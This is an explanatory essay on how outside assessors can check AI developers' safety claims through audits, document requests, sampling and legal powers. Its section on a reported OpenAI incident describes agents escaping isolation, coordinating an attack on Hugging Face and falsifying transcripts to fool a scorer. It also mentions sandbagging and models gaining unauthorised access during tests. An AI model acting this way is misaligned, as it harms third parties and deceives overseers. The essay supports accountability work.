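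AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor draws her conclusions mainly from direct evidence. She could confirm, for example, that the developer followed its release procedure for a particular launch. But the developer still supplies the records, and she assumes that the areas she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. A developer that left its riskiest model out of the records might well pass.

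With AAL-3 access, she could account for the company's computing power and so detect an undisclosed major training run. Her conclusions would assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant for parties who expect the other side to cheat, such as two governments that have signed a treaty. It relies little on the company's word, though a completely new method of evasion could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible at present.

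They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. Few assessors could pay for even the cheapest audit themselves, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. They propose that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

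### Errors of scope

An auditor can reach a wrong conclusion about a company even if she correctly assesses everything she examines. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An audit can mislead if it covers only the developer's best-behaved model. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the flagship may be true but not apply to the others.

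An audit can also go out of date when the configuration changes, even if the model's weights stay the same. The company might connect the model to a new tool, loosen a filter or change which of several models answers a request. Any of these changes can make a dangerous request that failed during the audit succeed. The weights may change too. Google DeepMind said in a survey that it had modified a model after its final safety tests.

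The other two errors concern how the parts fit together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may help someone who splits it across several, or who uses software that chains the model's answers into a longer plan. A company can also guard its public product well but leave the servers that store its weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards.

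An assessor can limit these errors by asking the developer for a signed list of every model in use above some level of ability, with the date of each significant change. The list would be another self-report, but if a model missing from it later turned up, the assessor could use the list to show that the developer had made a false statement.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. From 2008, the company sold about 482,000 cars in the United States that met the legal limits in the official emissions test but exceeded them on the road. The test runs the car through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, software in the cars detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and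 how long the engine had been running, then turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments that measured their emissions. The two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by between 5 and 35 times, although both had passed on the rollers. Volkswagen then told regulators for more than a year that technical faults and unusual driving conditions explained the results. It recalled the cars for a software update, which California's regulator tested and found inadequate. The company admitted what it had done only when the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

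The claim that the cars passed the test was true throughout. Anyone who reran the official test would have got the same result, because the software would have recognised the rerun too. An AI developer could do something similar by giving assessors' accounts a more cautious version of its model than customers get. This could also happen without dishonesty, if the engineers who set up the assessors' access used different filter settings from those in the public product.

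Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in a testing environment where the company can neither watch nor influence the tests. They also suggest comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to check that the models are the same. Auditors could more easily check whether the deployed model behaves as it did in testing by asking the same questions again through an ordinary customer account. The model itself, and not only the company, may distort the results. Auditors at AAL-2 would look for "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Repeating the questions through an ordinary account would not expose sandbagging if the model recognised them as a test there too.

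### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an exercise to measure how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task independently, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved.

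Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR published the findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They describe the terms of their access in unusual detail, so outsiders can judge what it was useful for.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Six resembled questions that METR had already published for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the exercise had contributed to the bad behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and whether the incident was part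 of a wider pattern. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, worth about $400,000.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or what was missing.

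OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. They traced a random sample of messages to the agents that sent them and found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check and put the share at roughly 30%. The second draft reported this gap as a limitation, and OpenAI invited the investigators back again for 15 and 16 August. This time it gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. It had chosen the transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could inspect.

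They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. When they repeated the sampling check, they matched 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them and nearly all the rest to a likely sender. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, and they could not work out the order of many key events until then. A report written after the two planned days would have missed both. It helped that the investigators could publish any limitation OpenAI did not fix. If OpenAI had left the gap in the evidence, its critics would have read that the investigators had seen less than a third of it.

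In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". They meant tests of a model's internals, which need more equipment than reading transcripts does. Even so, OpenAI later hosted outsiders during an emergency, so it will be harder for other developers to say that on-site access to records is impractical.

### Evidence the investigators could not fully trust

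Logs and transcripts are usually better evidence than interviews because systems create them as events happen, and not for the assessor's benefit. In this case, the agents had tampered with some of these records. In about 7% of the transcripts, the record of some of an agent's actions did not match what it had done. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer they believed would read their transcripts, and in the cases the investigators saw, they did not mention human readers as a target.

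All the falsification Wijk and colleagues found was small in scale and easy to spot. They think the true share is somewhat higher than 7%, since their search missed at least one case they knew about, and they could not rule out subtler tampering. An assessor who reads an AI system's logs therefore has to ask whether the system could have altered them, as well as whether the company did. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had, but neither fact rules out changes that OpenAI didn't know about.

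Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they say they might not have been able to tell if it had.

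Despite these problems, the main findings are well supported. The two large sets of records, the messages and the transcripts, largely matched on who did what. The investigators could also confirm some of OpenAI's statements with outside evidence. OpenAI said it ended the period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face separately reported cutting off the agents' access on that date, which matched the transcripts. OpenAI also said it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator control of an internal system then, but the investigators had no mandate to check this and attribute it to OpenAI.

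The investigators also found a clear example of why auditing only the flagship model is not enough. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. An assessor with excellent access to GPT-5.6 Sol could have written an accurate report on it without learning of the model that did most of the damage. The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

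### Who controlled the inquiry

The investigators' own account supports most of the critics' case that OpenAI controlled the inquiry. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, supplied the data, provided the model that analysed the data and decided what could be published. OpenAI itself has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and went on compromising its infrastructure after 13 July, but the dates it chose left both out of the investigation.

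The agreed questions also concerned the agents, not the people in charge of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was astonished by METR's findings in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). The day before, he had been disappointed by OpenAI's own report on the incident, in which he saw little reflection by the company on its decisions and safety culture. The investigators had no mandate to examine either. If OpenAI had privately assured them that managers responded quickly and well, they could not have verified it under these terms.

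Developers can also have information redacted from an assessor's report before publication. The investigators were guaranteed the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. Their private report contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, and they had to paraphrase the others. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, which might have helped readers understand why the agents behaved as they did.

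The investigators' main protection was a "redaction summary statement" on the first page, where they tell readers that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they have marked. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important and refused to let them describe the gap, they could have said so there. This is better than silent editing because readers at least know whether the investigators think anything important is missing. But readers cannot check that judgement without seeing what OpenAI removed.

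OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say that METR's dependence on good relations with AI companies affected their decisions during drafting and redaction, as did the concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. But they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions, and they describe OpenAI as very forthcoming with answers and data.

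The investigators' reply is convincing about the questions they answered. A company that wanted a flattering report would hardly have given them four times as many transcripts after they complained about gaps, and the published findings embarrass OpenAI. The reply does less to answer the complaint about scope, because investigators can be completely independent in how they answer questions and still have little say over which questions they get. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI runs its safety work.

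In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned an independent review with METR. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, legislators asked whether Anthropic would commit to publishing METR's findings in full, and by what date. Assessors should get an answer to that question before they start work, while they can still decline it.

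### The security cost of access

Developers often cite security as a reason to limit access, and assessors do get hacked. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that it had two security incidents earlier in the year. In March, one of its researchers put an AI-written application online with a flaw that silently disabled the login check. An attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR's staff were so used to heavy usage and strange error messages that they did not notice at first.

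In May, a different campaign targeted METR's public systems, possibly to gain access to the most advanced models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through a bug. METR had also mistakenly put some output from sensitive models in the database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that neither incident gave anyone sensitive information.

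METR sorts its data into four tiers: published material, work on public models, work on private models or hidden chains of thought, and highly sensitive information such as training methods and release dates. Its precautions worked fairly well in March, when the careless researcher had no access to the upper two tiers and so could not expose more sensitive data. They worked less well in May, when third-tier data turned up in a second-tier database. Assessors who request confidential information should expect developers to ask how it will be stored.

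The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to make those questions more systematic. For Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, it consulted 39 experts, including some from AI developers. Google supported the project, though the authors say that the views are their own. They list seven risks of giving outsiders access:

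- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what outsiders learn
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues rate these risks separately for six types of access, from querying the model to inspecting its internals and training data. They match the risks with precautions and say whether the developer, the assessor or both should be responsible for each precaution. METR's incidents in March and May would count as stolen credentials and accidental exposure. Neither came close to theft of a model, because METR's systems did not hold one. A table like RUSI's makes it easier to point out that a developer is confusing two very different risks if it refuses to let an assessor read some meeting notes because someone might steal its weights.

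The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, and says it may be infeasible to rerun a developer's test exactly if the method would reveal company secrets or if the developer cannot share the necessary infrastructure securely. That is reasonable for some tests, but the forum represents the companies that would have to give access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. The auditor would then have to judge whether "security" is an adequate justification, and a shared list of risks and precautions would help.

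Outside testing can also harm people who have no part in it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to the American radio station WDEZ. The pause was sensible, but it would have delayed any assessor who wanted to check a claim about those models' hacking abilities.

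Several arrangements can reduce the risks. Companies negotiating a merger often use "clean rooms", isolated digital spaces where a few approved people can study confidential data. Developers can lend assessors monitored laptops or have them work on the premises. Some software lets an assessor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the developer. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

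Working on the developer's premises protects its secrets well, but it can let the developer see work the assessor wants to keep private. The investigators at OpenAI wrote part of their first draft in its offices, and the next morning OpenAI sent the draft and some supporting material to their outside accounts. This may not have mattered much, since they were going to submit the report to OpenAI anyway. It would matter more to an assessor who suspected a false statement and did not want the company to see which records she had compared.

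The easiest way to protect sensitive information is to request only the access needed to check the claim. An assessor who wants to know whether a model can design a pathogen may need a version without safeguards, and the developer is right to be careful about where it runs. But checking whether a committee postponed a launch in March takes an hour with the minutes and the release calendar, at the company's offices if necessary, so security is a poor reason to refuse access to those records.

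## Requesting and testing documents

An assessor who has permission to read a company's records does better to request a specific document that must exist if the claim is true. The company then has to produce it or explain why it can't. If she instead requests "documents about your safety reviews", the company will choose what to send, and it will tend to send its best work.

A request like this could have settled a claim that OpenAI's board heard in the winter of 2022. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the directors that three "somewhat controversial" new features of GPT-4 all had approval from a safety committee that OpenAI ran together with Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Three approvals should have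 left three entries in the committee's minutes, or at least three emails telling engineers to go ahead, but a director who asked to see them would presumably have found a record of only one.

### The audit rule on oral answers

Financial auditors routinely question a company's staff, but under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, the answers alone are not enough to support a conclusion that one of the company's controls works. The international standard, ISA 500, has the same rule. The British text, FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), states that an answer may reveal an error in the accounts, but answers alone ordinarily cannot show that there are no errors. An auditor can therefore act on an admission, but she needs documents to back up an assurance, even one that the managers have signed.

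Auditors sometimes break the rule. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the SEC, lists "only performing inquiries" among the ways auditors have fallen short in addressing the risk of fraud. AI assessors are more tempted to do the same, because no standard requires them to go further and the people they talk to often know the subject better than they do.

### Writing the request

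The assessor starts with the written version of the claim that she and the speaker agreed on. For each part, she works out what records the company would have had to make at the time. For example, a committee that postpones a launch has to tell the engineers, so there should be a message, and testing a model uses computing power, which should appear in a log. She then requests each document by type, author and date, along with something from a different source to compare it with.

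| Claim | Record to request | Something to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a whistleblower policy | The policy and its earlier versions | The message that told staff about it |
| It reviewed Model X before release | The review, with reviewers' comments | The release system's log of who approved the launch, and when |
| Its safety team has 30 people | Payroll by team on a given date | The staff directory for that date |
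| A test found no dangerous ability | The model's raw answers and their scores | Computing logs for the test |
| It will pause if a model becomes too dangerous | The decision that adopted the promise | Instructions to the staff who would carry out the pause |

The assessor should prefer contemporaneous records, which people made at the time of the event for their own purposes. If a company reviewed a model in March and writes her a two-page summary in June, the summary is another self-report. Comments that engineers left on the draft in March are better evidence, especially if they are blunt. She should ask for the original file with its editing history, because a copy can omit or change information.

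The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, advises that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective (CAQ, 2019). Auditors look instead at what the reviewer did, such as which discrepancies he noticed and how he followed them up. Someone assessing an AI developer can examine a safety review in the same way. If the reviewer asked for another test, for example, the assessor can look for that test.

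The FRC warns auditors that they may be unable to retrieve electronic information after a certain period and may have to ask the company to keep it. Many companies automatically delete chat messages after a few weeks or months, so an assessor should first ask the developer to keep its records, before she has worked out which ones she wants to read.

If the company refuses to provide a document, the person checking the claim should record the refusal and the company's reason. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in some cases counts a refusal as audit evidence.

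### The list and the sample

Suppose a developer claims that it carried out a safety review before every model release in the past 18 months. The assessor should get a list of all the releases before she asks for any reviews, so that she knows how many reviews there should be. She should not reveal which releases she will check until she has the list, so that nobody can tidy the relevant files or leave an awkward release off the list.

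For each release she has chosen from the list, she then looks for a review dated before the launch. This can expose a release that nobody reviewed, but only if the release is on the list. To find releases missing from the list, she also has to check it against evidence that whoever wrote the list did not control, such as public announcements, the model names on customers' bills, or the log of the system that puts models into service. She can also check whether the folder of reviews contains one for a model that isn't on the list.

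The PCAOB treats whether recorded items are real and whether anything is missing as separate questions for auditors. It also requires an auditor who relies on a company's own information to test either the accuracy and completeness of that information or the controls meant to ensure them.

The assessor and the developer also need to agree on what counts as a release. A developer might leave out internal models, previews and updates in good faith, but these are the releases most likely to have skipped a review.

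### How many releases to check

Suppose the complete list has 40 releases, and 4 of them had no safety review. The assessor doesn't know this. She picks 10 at random and asks for their reviews. She will miss all four unreviewed releases if they are all among the 30 that she didn't pick. The chance of that is 30/40 for the first one, 29/39 for the second if the first was outside the sample, and so on:

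P(miss all four) = (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

So a sample of 10 leaves about a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong. If she picks 20, the top line becomes 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 and the chance falls to about 5%. Smaller numbers of missing reviews are harder to catch:

| Releases with no review | Sample of 10 finds none of them | Sample of 20 | Sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
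| 2 | 56% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

To compare this with the private assurance in the earlier example, suppose the assessor again starts out 70% confident, this time that the developer reviewed all 40 releases. Suppose also that the only alternative is that it skipped four. If she checks 10 releases at random and finds that all were reviewed, her confidence rises to 89%, about as far as the signed statement raised it. If she checks 20 and finds the same, it rises to 98%.

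All of this depends on the assessor choosing at random. If the developer picks the 10 releases and knows which four to avoid, the chance of missing those four is 100% and the assessor's confidence stays at 70%. However good the ten reviews are, she would have read the same ones if the claim were false. The PCAOB does not let auditors draw conclusions about a whole group from items selected for a particular reason, even if the auditors selected them. The transcripts that OpenAI first chose for METR's investigators had this problem.

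An incomplete list is just as damaging and harder to notice. If the developer leaves the four unreviewed releases off the list, the assessor can read the reviews for all 36 that remain and find nothing wrong. If it leaves off only two of them, a sample of 20 from the remaining 38 has about a 22% chance of missing the other two, though the assessor might think the risk is 5%.

With only 40 releases, she may as well check them all. Auditors do this when there are a few important items or when they can automate the test. Confirming that 40 dated reviews exist also takes much less time than judging whether they were any good. Sampling is more useful for claims about thousands of events, such as a claim that staff investigate every alarm from a monitoring system.

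A single missing review disproves a developer's claim that it reviews every release. But the assessor should ask about the review before reporting it missing, because someone may have filed it under the model's code name.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had misled users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside firm to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms.

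PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used it. Journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee revealed the scale of the data collection to the public in 2018.

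PwC examined an assertion by Facebook's managers about controls that the managers had described. PwC may have tested everything it set out to test, but a control can work as described and still not stop an app from passing data on. PwC's position was like that of an assessor who receives ten reviews chosen by the developer, except that Facebook chose the questions.

The FTC seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its 2019 order against Facebook, which came with a $5 billion penalty, required the assessor to do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing. No finding could rest primarily on assertions by Facebook's management. The assessor could still use managers' statements as evidence, and could hardly do without them, but needed other evidence to support each finding.

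### EY and Wirecard's missing cash

An assessor can ask for the right document and still receive a fake. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia. EY, one of the big four audit firms, had approved its accounts for years. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines that supposedly held the money said Wirecard was not their customer and the documents showing otherwise were false. Wirecard admitted the cash probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

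Much of the money was said to have been at a bank in Singapore before it moved to the Philippines. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY did not ask the Singapore bank directly whether it held the cash, and instead accepted documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee said to manage the accounts. EY said that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving several parties, and that even a very thorough audit might not uncover such a fraud. That is true of some frauds, but writing to the bank is a routine check, and the banks' replies ended this fraud quickly in 2020. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on certain important new clients for two years.

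Auditors call the missing step a confirmation, in which a third party writes directly to the auditor. The message must not pass through the company, and the auditor should find the third party's address herself. If the company supplies an electronic document that it says came from outside, the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out how the company got it. The auditor must also test either whether the company changed the document or the controls over how the company handled it.

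An AI assessor can use confirmations too. If a developer says that a government institute tested its model in February, she can ask the institute when it got access. If the developer forwards a favourable letter from a security firm, she can ask the firm for the full report. The institute or firm will often be under a confidentiality agreement, so the developer has to give it permission to answer, which a developer with nothing to hide can do in one email. She should also ask whether any agreement limited what the institute or firm could examine or report. The FRC similarly suggests that auditors can ask a company's customer to confirm that it has no "side agreement" with the company.

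In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), which writes the international auditing standards, proposed a revised ISA 500 that would make auditors examine documents more critically. Auditors must now "consider" whether information is reliable. They would instead have to evaluate its reliability, including its authenticity and possible bias where those matter, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The IAASB would also delete a phrase about "accepting records and documents as genuine" from a related standard, but it would not expect auditors to authenticate every document. The consultation runs until 15 December 2026.

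### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power, which AI researchers need for experiments.) The promise was public, but outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping it.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra "flex" compute between budgets. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote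 publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

In a letter that summer, published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research. OpenAI replied that it still upheld the pledge, which it said had always covered safety work across the company rather than in one team. Altman repeated on social media that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. OpenAI's answer to the senators' question included no figure for what it had allocated so far.

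The wording of the original announcement partly supports each side. OpenAI called the new Superalignment team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it had not promised all the compute to Superalignment. But it did promise the compute for controlling superintelligent AI, which is much narrower than "safety efforts", the later description. Under that description, OpenAI could also count work on stopping today's chatbots from giving dangerous advice.

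The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute at the end. Over its ten months, the team would have been due 20% of the compute under the first reading, 5% under the second and almost nothing under the third. The sources' account is strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the team 20% from the start, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the four years from the announcement end in July 2027.

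The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total has since tripled, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the current total. The senators' letter referred to 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, which would be a much larger promise.

An assessor could settle most of this with a few documents:

1. An inventory or set of contracts showing how much compute OpenAI had secured by the date of the announcement. She could ask the cloud provider to confirm the total.
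2. Any memo or message from 2023 that defined the 20% and its schedule. If OpenAI has none, that would support the source who said that there was no clear measure.
3. Every quarterly compute budget since the announcement. There should be about 14 by December 2026 if OpenAI has kept to the same practice, so she does not need a sample.
4. Requests for flex compute and the replies.
5. Usage logs, because a team can have a budget that it never gets to spend.

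The assessor would have to agree with OpenAI on what counts as safety work before opening the logs. Then she could trace some safety projects to the computing jobs they ran, and some jobs labelled "safety" back to their projects, to see whether OpenAI had relabelled ordinary product work. OpenAI might reasonably want to keep its total compute secret, but she could publish the percentage used for safety without the total.

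### Compliance reviews and internal audit

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework. To test such a broad claim, someone would have to go through the framework one commitment at a time and request the records for each. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent outsider do this for each company. It describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review, which differ in things such as who carries it out, what information the reviewer can use and how much they publish.

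Nobody seems to do this work now. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that any current outside check covers compliance with safety frameworks. Outside evaluators mostly test specific model abilities, and security certificates cover a different subject. The researchers suggest that developers set up internal audit teams, as listed companies and banks commonly do. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, and in principle can see everything.

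Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of governance, such as who can approve a release or override an objection. They rate governance audits cheapest and least disruptive to releases, and expect their results to stay valid longest. They rate model audits worst on all three. The minutes and approvals needed to check an unrecorded claim about a decision fall under governance audits, the cheapest kind. But annual audits may be too infrequent, since major models come out roughly every 110 days.

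Internal audits would give an outside assessor new documents to request: the auditors' reports to the board, managers' replies, and records of whether the company fixed the problems. These are all written for internal use. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already assign responsibility for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or its equivalent, so an assessor can ask for that specific report.

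Internal auditors still depend on the company for their salaries. Gomez and colleagues accept that an in-house team raises more doubts about independence than an outside firm would, and one of their options combines an internal head of audit with outside specialists. It would also help if only the board could dismiss the head of audit, and if the assessor could speak to that person without managers present.

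### Cost, secrecy and papers written for the auditor

A full review of a company's framework would take a lot of money and safety staff time. A request about one claim takes much less of both, which is a good reason to ask about fewer claims but a poor reason for the company to refuse to show anything.

Minutes may contain secrets, such as an unreleased product or a security flaw, alongside the decision the assessor wants to read about, but the company can redact the secrets first. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting access to part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise documents that the company cannot share. If an AI system writes the summaries, the assessor would need to know which documents it received, because otherwise the company could again choose her evidence.

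*Third-Party Compliance Reviews* also lists damage to a company's reputation as a drawback. The company should bear that damage if the finding is accurate, but it needs a chance to correct a wrong finding before publication. This is easier when both sides are looking at the same documents.

The objection that records will become less honest is harder to answer. Once a company expects requests for its safety reviews, employees may write the reviews with the assessor in mind. Lawyers will advise them to leave out speculation, and the real argument may take place by phone instead. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", in which companies produce whatever the standard requires and learn nothing from it.

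Requiring a company to file a dated review before each launch has some value, because the company must at least give someone the job, and some of those people will do it properly. The assessor can also rely more on records that employees don't create for her, such as computing logs, calendar entries and changes to the model's settings. These are harder to fake because they have to be consistent with one another, and she can vary which ones she asks for.

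She can also check whether the reviews ever changed anything. In 40 real reviews, somebody should have asked for another test, objected to a launch date or made the engineers tighten a filter, and the logs should show it. If she finds 40 approvals and no changes, she has confirmed that the reviews exist, but she still has no evidence for the company's claim that safety staff can delay a launch.

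## Documents and testimony obtained by legal power

A developer can refuse an outside assessor's request or share only its best work. It has less choice when a regulator or court asks, because they can name the documents they want, set a deadline and punish a false answer.

A favourable answer is stronger evidence when the punishment for lying is heavier. In the earlier worked example, a signed statement raised the assessor's belief in a safety review from 70% to 88%, assuming that 30% of the developers that skipped the review would still sign. If the threat of a heavy fine cut that share to 10%, a favourable answer would raise her belief to about 96%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the threat of a fine doesn't prevent errors that nobody at the company has noticed.

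The developer still has some control, since it normally searches its own files. If a regulator asks for every failed test and receives 36 out of 40, it can punish the developer only if it finds out about the other four. The developer's lawyers will also read each question as narrowly as they can.

### The EU's power to demand documents

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, and the European Commission enforces its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office could deal with companies only informally until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to compel them.

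The main power is in Article 91 of the EU AI Act. It lets the European Commission demand the documentation that the Act already obliges a company to write, plus any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the company is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines. Someone with legal authority to represent the company must supply the answer. Its lawyers may do this, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is "incomplete, incorrect or misleading", so it can't disown the answer as it could an engineer's remark in a meeting.

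Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for negligence as well as for intent, so managers who believe an answer is true still have a reason to check it first. The company can respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

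If a company's answers to an Article 91 request are not enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can request access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Neither article lets officials enter the company's offices and look through its records.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, remarks that the "Simple request for information" was not as simple as its title. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted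 to know:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Developers give assessors private assurances on all these subjects. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some companies had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

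Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and that the company risks a fine only after that. Article 101 does not include this step and leaves the detailed procedure to later rules.

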